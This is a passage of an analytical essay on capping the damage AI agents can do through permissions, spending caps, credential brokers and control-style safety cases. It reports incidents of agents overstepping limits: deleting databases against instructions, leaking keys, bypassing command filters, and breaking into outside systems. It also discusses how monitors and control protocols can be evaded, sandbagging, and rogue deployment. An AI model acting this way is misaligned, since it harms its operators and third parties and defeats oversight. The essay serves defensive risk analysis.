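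However, airlines accept this risk because somebody has to control the aircraft. The support agent can answer customers and correct their addresses without being able to delete the database. The example of pilots therefore gives a company little reason to grant destructive authority that a job does not need. The example is more relevant to jobs that require this authority, such as repairing a live database in an emergency.

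Failure rates are most useful for the ordinary equipment around the agent. For instance, a company can test how often a backup fails to restore. If each of two independent backups fails once in 50 attempts, both will fail about once in 2,500. That calculation is sound only if the agent cannot reach either backup, because an agent that can delete both could make them fail together.

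## Working out and limiting the worst an agent could do

An engineer has to trace everything an agent can reach before promising that it cannot reach the backups. Using outside limits to bound the damage depends on this kind of work, because somebody has to establish how much damage the agent could do and then choose limits that reduce it to an amount the company can bear. The calculation assumes that the limits hold, which is harder to guarantee for models that are good at breaking into systems.

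### Defining the worst case

Stated exactly, the worst-case loss is a maximum over every sequence of actions that the agent's authority allows:

worst-case loss = max over s in S(A, T) of [damage(s) − restored(s)]

A is the agent's authority, and T is the longest it could run before somebody stops it. S(A, T) is the set of all action sequences possible with that authority in that time. For each sequence s, damage(s) is what it would cost, including cleanup, and restored(s) is the part the company could recover.

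The maximum covers sequences of actions because an agent can do great harm by repeating or combining steps that look harmless one at a time, as Boeing found with repeated activations of MCAS. The formula doesn't include probability, so a year without a mistake doesn't change the result. A company can reduce the result only by giving the agent less authority, stopping it sooner or undoing more of its damage.

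Damage has to include harm to other people, such as customers whose details leak or the owner of a website the agent attacks. A company that counted only its own financial losses would give an agent with open internet access far too much freedom.

An assessor can work backwards from the things that could be lost to the ways the agent might reach them, since nobody can list every sequence in S(A, T).

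### Four steps, worked for the support agent

She begins by listing every credential the agent can reach, including those nobody gave it, because agents sometimes go looking for credentials. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who asked a coding agent to debug an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's computer, found secret keys in a settings file, and put them into a command that exposed them in an outside service's logs.

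*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% of the harm fell outside the project the agent was working on. That harm was split about equally among system files, the user's personal files, and stored passwords and keys. A coding agent usually runs with its user's own privileges, so any list of what it could damage has to start with everything on that user's machine.

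Suppose the assessor finds that the support agent can use a payment key, a database login and an email account. She also finds an old maintenance password for the company's backups, which somebody left in the folder that holds the agent's instructions. For each credential, she writes down everything it allows its holder to do, which may be much more than its creator intended.

Then she considers what the tools can do in combination. The support agent can change the email address on a customer's account and send messages to that address. Each is an ordinary part of the job, but together they let the agent send any customer's order history to anyone, by changing the address first. Twelve tools make only 66 pairs, which a person could check in an afternoon, but longer chains soon become too numerous to check. It is quicker to ask what private information the tools as a whole can read and where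 they can send it.

The third step is to mark the damage that nobody can undo. Among the reports whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, 40% involved a permanent loss, total or partial, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. A company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot make its customers' leaked addresses private again. The assessor should count a loss as restorable only if somebody has practised restoring it from a copy the agent cannot reach.

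The last step is to multiply. For any loss the agent can repeat:

total loss = loss per action × actions per day × days until somebody stops it

For refunds this gives $100 × 1,000 × 1 = $100,000. But 1,000 a day is just the number of tasks customers bring. Unless software enforces it as a limit, a deceived agent could issue refunds in a loop until the payment account ran out. At one refund a second, an account holding $2 million would be empty in less than six hours.

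A daily limit should cover any 24-hour period. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can pay 1,000 refunds just before midnight and 1,000 just after. The agent could also use up the whole day's allowance in a few minutes, so noticing the problem sooner may not reduce the loss. A limit of 42 refunds in any hour allows about the same daily total, but a company that notices the problem within the hour loses at most $4,200.

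A single command could destroy the database, so time hardly matters. The loss would be $5 million, because the maintenance password lets the agent destroy the backups as well. If the company keeps tested backups under separate credentials, the loss falls to about $20,000, say $12,000 in sales while staff restore the data and $8,000 to re-enter whatever changed since the last backup. If the company has 200,000 customers and a leak costs $10 for each of them, the loss from a leak is $2 million, and backups would not reduce it. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

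A failing agent could do all of this on the same day, so the assessor adds the losses together:

| Loss | No limits | Refund limit and separate backups | Tight enough for this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $2 million | $100,000 | $5,000, with a daily cap on the total paid |
| Database | $5 million | $20,000 | $5,000, with 250 address changes a day and no power to delete |
| Leaked customer data | $2 million | $2 million | Very little, if the agent sees one customer's record at a time and can write only to that customer |
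| Total | $9 million | $2.12 million | About $10,000 |

The company can afford to lose at most $10,000 in a day, so the limits in the middle column are not enough, even though they remove more than three-quarters of the loss. The final column also requires a fix for the email trick, because the agent could change an address in one task and email it in the next. The email tool should therefore use only addresses that have been on the account for, say, a week.

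### Limits that work without the agent's judgement

Companies often try to limit what an agent can do by giving it written instructions. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock rejects this approach: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Crane's rules at PocketOS told the agent never to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but the agent ran one without being asked.

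Filters that look for dangerous commands are a weak limit on what an agent can do. A filter may block `rm`, the usual Unix command for deleting a file, but an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed because it judged the text of a command rather than its effect. In another 77, an agent bypassed the rules on its file tools, or could have, by running ordinary shell commands. An effective limit has to apply where the effect happens, in the payment service, the database, the file system or the network.

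**Credentials.** In Silverlock's design, a broker issues a new credential for each task, which names the agent, the task and the person the agent is acting for. The credential expires when the task ends. It works only with a secret key that the harness holds and the model never sees, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. A ten-minute token would have expired long before PocketOS's agent came across it in a file. But that agent did its damage in nine seconds, so a credential has to be narrow in scope as well as short-lived. Abdelwahab lists Railway tokens whose access ranges from a whole account down to one environment of one project.

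**Caps on money and rate.** Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up a small test database on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agent chose a large business-grade service at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The right set-up would have cost about $30. Nobody had attacked the agent. The loss grew because nobody noticed the modest monthly charges, and a spending cap would have limited it even if nobody was checking.

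**Outbound network lists.** A company can allow an agent to connect only to listed addresses. Silverlock calls for this in addition to checks on the agent's tools, because an agent that can open any connection can bypass the tools and their checks. If one layer has a bug, the other may still stop the action. However, network equipment can usually detect where data is going but not what it contains, so the agent can still leak data if the list includes a site where anyone may post.

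**Disposable copies.** Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that takes snapshots as an agent works and holds back its changes until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as they did without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. This is good evidence that at least one strong limit need not hinder routine work. But YoloFS works only for changes to files, not for actions such as payments, and somebody still has to spot a bad change before accepting it.

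A company can keep backups under separate credentials and also delay deletions. The 48-hour delay described in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) protects a customer who notices a deletion in that time, provided the agent cannot end the delay early.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting the limits on an agent, with a sandbox around the program, then restrictions on files, the network and the rate of requests, and a budget cap outermost. The order makes sense because a budget cap still works when nobody understands how the agent got past the other layers. Huang and Zhou also note that tighter limits make the agent less useful.

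### The Rule of Two and the Agent Access Model

Some combinations of permissions are dangerous enough that designers have made rules about them. Meta published the best-known one, the "Rule of Two", in October 2025. It concerns three properties an agent may have:

- It processes input from people the company has no reason to trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

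Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a job needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, or something equally dependable has to check its actions. The reasoning is that theft by prompt injection fails unless the thief has a way to get malicious text in, something worth stealing, and a way to send out what they steal.

The support agent has all three properties because it reads customers' messages, sees their records and can send refunds and emails. The company could split the work between two agents. One reads the customer's message and fills in a form with an order number and an amount. The other acts on the form and never sees the message. An attacker could still ask for a refund he is not owed, but he could not pass instructions to the second agent through fields that accept only numbers.

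The rule is easy to apply because it ignores quantities, but for the same reason it cannot limit the size of a loss. A tool that can pay out $1 counts the same as one that can pay out $1 million. The rule also does not address agents that go wrong without encountering any malicious text.

The Agent Access Model goes further by reducing an agent's authority during a task and never increasing it. For each kind of task, somebody writes a template that lists what the task may involve. When a task begins, software compares the template with the permissions of the person who started it. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in both, and these set the ceiling for that task.

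During the task, software checks every action against the ceiling and against what the task has already touched. The template also marks certain events as protected, such as reading financial records. When one occurs, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes some of the agent's permissions. The harness gives the model the records only after every part of the system has confirmed that those permissions are gone.

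Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts overnight. It collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers, and posts a summary for the finance team. At the start it can also open support cases with the processor. The processor's report counts as protected, so the harness removes the agent's access to the processor before the model sees the report. One of the ledger entries contains a prompt injection with instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness refuses because the agent no longer has access. The agent cannot leak the history through its summary either, because the summary's fixed format allows numbers but no free text.

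Nothing that happens during the task can restore a permission, not even a person's approval. If the work needs more authority, somebody has to start a new task, and any protected data that goes into it normally brings its restrictions along. So if A₀ is the agent's authority at the start and A₁, A₂ and so on are its authority after each later step, then:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

When an agent can lose permissions during a task but never gain them, anything it can do later was already possible at the start. The assessor can therefore calculate the worst-case loss once, from the starting permissions, and that figure is an upper bound for the whole task. If the agent could gain permissions as it worked, the assessor would have to trace every way it might do so.

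Under this model, an agent doesn't gain permissions by behaving well during a task. A person may widen the template for future tasks after reviewing the log of past ones, but Silverlock warns against treating repeated refusals as a sign that a template is too narrow, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

The Agent Access Model is a design, and Silverlock reports no trials of it. He concedes that it cannot stop a leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, or through any route that bypasses the checks. He also sees an open problem in handling an agent that serves several people with different access rights at once. The Trust Ratchet is mainly meant to prevent leaks and does less to prevent destruction. If a template lets an agent delete a database, the agent might do so before any protected event removes that permission.

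### The method applied to three incidents

Replit, which makes AI coding software, built the agent that deleted the executives' records during the freeze of July 2025. An assessor would have found the danger at the first step, because the agent's login could write to the live database. She would have put the worst-case loss at the whole database, except anything backed up out of the agent's reach, without having to predict why an agent might delete it. The freeze was only an instruction, so it would not have lowered her estimate. The company could have enforced it by replacing the agent's login with a read-only one until the freeze ended.

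PocketOS is a harder test, and accounts of it differ. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deleted the database, and then looked for the backups and deleted those too. Smith's article draws on an interview with the head of a company that sells protection for such keys. But the credential was a Railway token, not an AWS key. Crane, whose database was deleted, and Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, disagree about much of the accident, but both describe a Railway token with access to the whole account, and Railway's changelog confirms it. Both also reproduce the same command, which went to Railway.

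Smith is also wrong about the backups, as neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes a second search. Crane writes that the backups were stored in the same volume as the data, so the command that deleted the data deleted them too. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway kept separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

One call was enough to delete the data and its backups, because the same credential could reach both. If the agent had searched for the backups and deleted them separately, a company learning from the accident might reasonably worry most about what its agents are trying to do.

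Crane would have needed two of the four steps to see the danger. He would have had to list every credential on the machine, which would have included the token, and then check what the token could do, including whether it could delete the backups. Faster detection would have made no difference, because Crane told Railway within ten minutes and the data had already been gone for most of that time.

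At first Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. The accident happened on a Friday, and on Saturday morning car-rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything from copies that Crane had not known he could count on. An assessor should not assume a recovery like that when estimating the possible loss. The loss also includes the days of disruption, which recovering the data could not undo.

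In the third incident, the agents' job was to gather information. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the agents read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and also read census data. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no access to private information, and most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

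Some agents went beyond reading the SEC information and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had told them to do, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In another case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI also tried a crude hack on one of the department's websites. The attempt failed, and OpenAI had not confirmed it when the company paused training of its latest models.

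The harm was slight, but the incident is a good test of the second step. An agent given an open internet connection for "research on the web" can do more than the reading that phrase suggests. It can also fill in forms, publish posts, use any key it finds and attack any site it reaches, and its worst-case loss has to include all of that. A company that wanted an agent only to read government data could have limited it to the government's addresses, so that it had nowhere else to post. That would not have stopped the agent from attacking a site at one of those addresses. To prevent that, the company would have to give the agent a copy of the data or a tool that can only fetch pages.

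Detection was slow too. The incidents happened over the summer, and OpenAI disclosed them in late September as part of a continuing review. When a loss is hard to notice, an assessor should probably assume that weeks will pass before anyone stops it, even at a company with strong reasons to watch its agents closely.

The Rule of Two might have allowed all three agents to work unsupervised. The coding agents at Replit and PocketOS had sensitive access and the power to change things, but neither accident is reported to have involved malicious text from outsiders. OpenAI's agents read untrusted web pages and could post, but their task involved no private data. The rule is a reasonable defence against theft by prompt injection, which is what Meta designed it for, but it does not replace working out the worst-case loss.

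### What accident reports can and cannot show

These three cases became public because they were striking, and larger collections have the same selection problem. Al Hasan and Biswas gathered 16,586 user-reported issues for 13 AI coding tools and models on GitHub. They filtered these with language models and then by hand, and confirmed 547 failures that had affected safety. The most common kind, in 40% of cases, was an agent ignoring an explicit instruction. About a quarter involved destruction of data or code, and in 18% an agent got past access controls.

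They graded each failure on a five-point scale. A high-severity failure takes a lot of manual work to recover from, and a critical one does immediate and irreversible harm. They rated 326 of the 547 failures, nearly 60%, as high-severity (176) or critical (150).

The share of agents' failures that are severe could be far below 60%, because people are much more likely to publicly report losing a day's work than a badly named file. Suppose agents fail 10,000 times and only 100 of the failures, or 1%, are severe. If users report half of the severe failures and one in 300 of the rest, the collection will contain 50 severe failures and 33 minor ones, making 60% of the reported failures severe. Al Hasan and Biswas also removed bugs that had no effect on operations, which raises the share further.

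They acknowledge that reports skew towards severe failures and that their data cannot show how often a task goes wrong. They nevertheless conclude that the risk of catastrophe "scales directly" with an agent's autonomy, because 65% of the failures in bug fixing and 68% in system setup were severe, compared with less than half in documentation. Agents may well do more harm when a job lets them change more. But the comparison covers only reported failures, and users may be more likely to report a broken server than a bad paragraph.

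The count also misses some serious failures. Companies often deal with accidents privately, and people cannot report a leak they never discover. In 8% of the cases Zhong and colleagues could classify, the affected user did not know about the harm, and security researchers reported it instead.

An assessor can still use these collections of accident reports, because a worst-case loss does not depend on how often something happens. One reliable report of an agent searching a computer for passwords is enough reason for her to add every password on that computer to her list. The collections cannot provide a failure rate, which a company needs when deciding whether to check each refund.

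### The objection that the worst case has no limit

A critic could say that this exercise is hopeless because the worst case is either infinite or impossible to imagine. Archit Lohokare, the security executive whom Smith interviewed, said that if the server connecting an agent to its tools has a flaw, "the blast radius becomes infinite". A support agent with an email account might libel a customer, leak news of a merger, or send a message that starts a panic. Nobody could list every possibility, and an assessor could always add a worse one. The assumed-failure rule, taken literally, would then forbid every agent from doing anything.

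An assessor can limit the losses she can name without foreseeing how an agent might cause them. For a payment account, she needs to know how much it holds and how fast money can leave it, not how the agent might come to empty it. A company has a limited number of accounts, databases and outside connections, even though there are endless ways to misuse them. The large-exposures limit on banks works the same way.

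Accepting this reply means accepting that the $10,000 total for the support agent is not the most the agent could ever cost the company. The total covers refunds, the database and customer data, but not a libellous email. The assessor can reduce what she has missed by forbidding everything the job does not require. For example, she can allow the agent to send emails only from an approved set of fixed templates. This rules out the libel, the leaked merger and the panic, including versions of them that she never thought of.

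For some permissions, she will not find any limit on the damage. An agent that can run any command and connect to any address could harm people the company has never dealt with, and nobody can estimate how much, so the critic is right about that agent. Under the assumed-failure rule, the company should not deploy it until somebody has removed enough of its authority that the worst damage it could do can be estimated.

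## Safety cases that hold even if the model means harm

The estimate that the support agent could lose at most about $10,000 a day is correct only if every limit behind it holds. An agent that only makes mistakes will rarely get past a cap that the payment service enforces. But a capable agent trying to get past it might find a flaw in the service, a forgotten password or an employee it could talk into raising the cap. A company that deploys a capable agent therefore needs some reason to think the limits would stop it if it tried.

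A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It applies only to that use, so a safety case for an agent that answers customers' questions doesn't cover the same agent once somebody asks it to repair databases.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) divides the arguments a developer could make that a system is safe into four kinds. The paper is about catastrophes, but the same arguments apply to smaller losses.

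| Argument | What the developer claims | The same claim about the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The model is not skilled enough to write a command that deletes the database |
| Control | The AI could not cause one given the measures around it | The agent's database account has no power to delete |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could do great harm but behaves well | The agent could delete the database but reliably doesn't |
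| Deference | Credible AI advisers assert that the AI is safe | Another model, with a good record of judging agents, vouches for this one |

They list the arguments in the order developers will need them as AI becomes more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, because developers have relatively well-established methods for arguing it. The other three arguments had no established methods, and nobody had tried them under real-world pressure.

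Inability arguments are already useless for everyday business losses, because almost any current agent can write a command that deletes a database. The agent at PocketOS deleted one with a single command.

Setting an agent's permissions by how reliably it tests depends on a trustworthiness argument, usually a weak one, in which a clean record is taken as evidence of good character. If permissions are instead set by the damage the agent could do if it failed, a company can't rely on trustworthiness arguments, or on deference to an adviser that is only vouching for the agent's character. The company can still argue that a failed agent would lack the skill to do much harm, or that something would stop it.

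### A short safety case for the support agent

A control-style safety case is one that holds even if the model is trying to cause harm, because its surroundings would prevent or limit it. For the support agent, the company would have to show that an agent doing its worst could not cost more than about $10,000 in a day through refunds, the database and leaked records. It could argue this in five steps:

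1. The agent can reach only the payment service, one database account and the email tool. Engineers have searched its machine for stray credentials and tried to connect from it to everything else on the network.
2. Those services refuse anything beyond the agent's limits. Testers have sent them forbidden requests directly, such as a refund above the daily total, a deletion, and an email to an address that a customer added that morning.
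3. The agent cannot raise its own limits or get an employee to raise them. A red team, meaning people hired to attack the company's own systems, had the agent's access for two weeks and failed.
4. If a limit breaks anyway, somebody will notice and cut the agent off. In unannounced drills, an engineer disables a limit on a test copy and times the response.
5. Nothing relevant has changed since the tests. If anyone adds a tool or a credential, or the vendor replaces the model, the testers start again.

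This argument doesn't rely on the agent's three months without a bad edit, because an agent waiting for a better opportunity to do harm would have the same record.

The third step is the weakest, because the red team's failure shows only that those particular people could not do it in two weeks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that control arguments in general assume the red team's attacks are at least as good as anything the model could come up with. That assumption is reasonable for a cheap model that answers customers' emails, but doubtful for a model as good as human experts.

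### What the safety case adds to limits on permissions

Neither setting permissions by worst-case loss nor making a control-style safety case relies on the agent behaving well. Permission limits cap the loss from any failure, so nobody has to predict what the agent will try. If the agent's account is denied permission to delete records, engineers mainly have to check that the restriction works and that the agent has no other way to delete them.

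A safety case is much harder to make when the job requires a dangerous permission. An agent that repairs live databases in emergencies must be able to change almost anything in them. The company cannot take that power away, so it has to show that a safeguard, such as having an engineer approve every command, would stop the agent from misusing it.

Suppose the engineers catch 99% of destructive commands on average, but only 80% near the end of a night shift (these figures are also invented). About one in 100 destructive commands gets through if the agent makes mistakes at random times, but one in five does if it deliberately waits for the end of the night shift. The company can use the average catch rate for mistakes, but for an adversary it has to use the rate at the worst hour, which it can learn only by testing the engineers then.

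Monitoring after the event has a different gap. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the company's automatic monitors checked at least 10% of the prompts that most of its staff gave to its coding agent. Suppose the monitors picked prompts at random and recognised every harmful act in their sample. Their chance of catching at least one of n harmful acts would be:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.9^n

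If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each act of sabotage, it has a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22 acts and a 99% chance of catching at least one of 44. Such monitoring is a fairly good defence against sabotage that takes dozens of steps. It is almost no defence against a single destructive command, because even if the monitor caught the command, it would be too late. Anthropic relies on monitoring mainly against longer plans. It argues that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could be enough for it to withdraw the model from important work or watch it much more closely.

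### Two opposite uses of capability evaluations

People draw opposite conclusions from a high score on a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. The score is a reason to give the agent more authority because it is evidence of competence, but also a reason to give it less because a more capable agent could do more damage if it failed.

In one test in Anthropic's February report, Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had set a 300-fold speedup as the mark for about 40 hours of expert work. A manager looking for an engineer would welcome that result, but Anthropic counted it as a reason to worry that the model was close to the level at which it would need stricter safeguards.

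Under the assumed-failure rule, a company no longer uses capability evaluations to justify raising the limit on an agent's authority, but it needs them to measure how much harm the agent could do if it failed. Competence still matters for deciding whether the agent is worth using, but it doesn't affect how large a loss the company can survive.

The rule requires these evaluations because a more skilled agent can do more with the same permissions. A sandbox with an undiscovered flaw may not confine a model skilled enough to find it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). The break-in is strong evidence that an agent can reach more than its permissions allow.

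A company can therefore increase its worst-case loss by switching to a more capable model, even if it changes no permissions. So it should prefer the least capable model that does the job well. Buyers who go by benchmark scores usually choose the most capable model instead.

Tests can establish an agent's reach even if they can't establish how likely its worst failures are. One success is enough to show that an agent can do something, whereas testers need millions of runs to show that it almost never does it.

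A failed attempt shows much less than a successful one. The testers may have given the model poor tools, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the code-speeding test, a new software set-up more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance compared with Anthropic's standard one. An assessor should treat a test result as the least the model can do. If a test understates the damage an agent could do, the company gives it too much access. That is dangerous, whereas understating its competence is only wasteful because the company gives it too little to do.

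Competence and reach also call for different tests. A company should test competence with the tools and safeguards it plans to use. To measure reach, testers should give the model the best tools they can find and turn its safeguards off, which makes the testing hazardous. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had internet access only because somebody had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment.

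### How Anthropic argues that its own models are safe

AI developers give their own agents more authority than almost anyone else does, and Anthropic has published several reports on whether those agents could contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic concluded in an October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report and agreed about the overall risk, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident in its monitoring and in the model's lack of inclination to misbehave.

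The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 combines evidence about the model's character, its ability and its opportunity to do harm. On character, earlier models had shown no sign of hidden goals in wide use, and Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 found none. On ability, the model struggled with long projects and could not plan anything complex without writing its reasoning down, where a monitor could read it. Sandboxes, human review of code, monitors, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) limited its opportunity. Anthropic calls its expectations from before training, its findings on character and ability, and its safeguards "all load-bearing" for most of the dangers it considered.

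Anthropic examined eight routes to catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or doing safety research badly on purpose. On every route, it rated the protection from the model's lack of inclination to cause harm at least as high as the protection from monitoring and related safeguards. It rated lack of inclination as strong protection on three routes and moderate on five, and the safeguards as moderate on five and weak on three.

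Anyone who applies the assumed-failure rule to this report has to ignore the ratings for character and rely on the safeguards and the model's limited ability. Anthropic itself considered these safeguards moderate or weak, and they included automatic monitors it had never tested from end to end. The evidence that the model's ability was limited was also getting weaker. Opus 4.6 had scored so high on most of the automated tests of AI research skill that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out a dangerous level. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Anthropic called this argument "more tenuous than for any previous model".

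In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the supporting claims, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also relied partly on a short track record, saying it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

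METR also studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a later summary, its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing. The podcaster Robert Wiblin writes more firmly that AI models now have the means, the motive and the opportunity at all four companies. METR's more cautious wording is preferable, but if it is right even about ability and motive, safety has to depend mainly on limiting the agents' opportunity.

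By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The assessment included Model 2, which Anthropic was using internally and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

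Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument in eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Another covers the situation that a control-style safety case addresses, in which a model has undetected harmful aims across most of its work. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe in that situation. It bases its reassurance mostly on a separate claim that such severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist.

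The report sets out the argument honestly. Anthropic's case for its most capable models rests on their trustworthiness, supported by the claim that they could not hide bad behaviour well, so Anthropic lacks a strong control-style safety case for them. The report even includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a small step towards deference.

Outside checks on the August report have been uneven. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November review of a different section, on the danger that AI could greatly speed up research. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic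 risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company whose safety case relies on its models being unable to cause serious harm has to know when they cross such a threshold, and here two well-informed organisations could not agree on whether they had.

The summer's incidents are also a reason not to treat a model's character and the limits on its opportunities as independent protections. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two flaws it had already described in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The misconfiguration gave the models an opportunity to do harm, and the flaws made them more likely to take it. If the tests that turn off a model's safeguards are also the ones people configure carelessly, multiplying a small chance of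 bad character by a small chance of a broken limit would badly understate the risk.

### Whether the limits will hold against stronger models

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* makes the most serious objection to relying on limits. Inability and control arguments both work only while the model's capabilities are below some threshold. As models improve, inability arguments fail first, and control arguments fail once no red team can match the model. Developers of sufficiently advanced systems will then have to argue that the model can be trusted. If that is right, setting permissions by assuming the model will fail works only for agents that are not yet very dangerous.

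One reply is that some limits hardly depend on the agent's skill. The company could put $5,000 into a separate account each morning and let the support agent pay refunds only from that account. The agent could not refund more than the account holds. It also could not erase a backup on a disconnected drive. It could still persuade an employee to top up the account or connect the drive, so the company would need to restrict what its staff can do at the agent's request.

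Limiting an agent's permissions works well for narrow jobs but poorly for an AI developer's own agents. An agent that does safety research needs broad access to code and computers. It could also do harm just by producing bad research that people believe, which spending caps and disconnected drives don't prevent.

A second reply is that safeguards can improve along with the models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused model testing for two weeks and invested more in AI systems that monitor agents during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). ABC News reports that OpenAI wrote that its standards "must stay ahead" of the growing risks. But nothing guarantees that safeguards will improve as fast as models. In February, the monitors for Opus 4.6 also ran on its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, so the two models may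 well have shared blind spots.

The best reply is that the objection doesn't support giving agents more authority. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that there were no well-established methods for arguing that a model is trustworthy, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's tests suggest that developers still lack good methods. If nobody can show either that the limits would hold or that the model deserves trust, the company has no safety case. It should reduce the agent's authority, use a weaker model or not deploy the agent.

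Keeping a model from customers removes only part of the risk. Anthropic has done this with Model 2, but it expects a substantial share of the sabotage risk to come from use inside the company, where models get powerful access earliest. The company with the support agent is in a much easier position because it can choose a model that is good at answering customers and bad at breaking into computers. A developer trying to build the most capable model in the world would have to give up that aim to use a weaker one.

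## What limits cost, and when reliability should buy more authority

A company that assumes its agent will fail may have to use a less capable model, pay staff to check the agent's work, wait longer for each task, and do by hand the jobs it won't let the agent do. The premise companies most often reject is that limits are worth these drawbacks, and whether they are right depends largely on the limit.

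### A break-even calculation for both rules

Suppose that letting the agent act without a human check saves an amount b on each task, and that each task has a probability p of causing a loss L. A check that never misses anything prevents an average loss of p × L. Skipping the check therefore pays when:

p < b/L

The manager doesn't know p. But after n runs without a failure, the rule of three gives her an upper bound of about 3/n, and she can be fairly confident that skipping the check pays once this bound is below b/L. That takes:

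n ≈ 3L/b clean runs

The measured-reliability rule increases n, and the assumed-failure rule reduces L. With the support agent's $2 check, the formula gives:

| Greatest loss from one failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (a mistaken refund) | 1 in 50 | 150 | Under 4 hours |
| $20,000 (the database, with separate backups) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
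| $5 million (the database, unprotected) | 1 in 2.5 million | 7.5 million | 20 years |

Putting the backups out of the agent's reach makes the loss 250 times smaller, so the company needs 250 times less evidence. An engineer can probably make this change in a few days. Without it, the agent would have to work for two decades without an incident to provide enough evidence.

The evidence also costs money. If a person checks every task while the record builds up, the company pays b for each of 3L/b runs, or 3L in total, whatever each check costs. That is $300 for refunds, $60,000 for the backed-up database and $15 million for the unprotected one. Simulated tests at ten cents each would reduce the cost for the unprotected database to $750,000. If separate backups cost $10,000 a year (another invented figure), the manager can tell they are worth buying without knowing how likely the agent is to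 fail.

If the agent gets one refund wrong, its record is still useful. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the manager needs about 240 refunds instead of 150 to reach the same bound. But with the unprotected database, one failure ends the experiment and could put the company out of business.

### What the calculation leaves out

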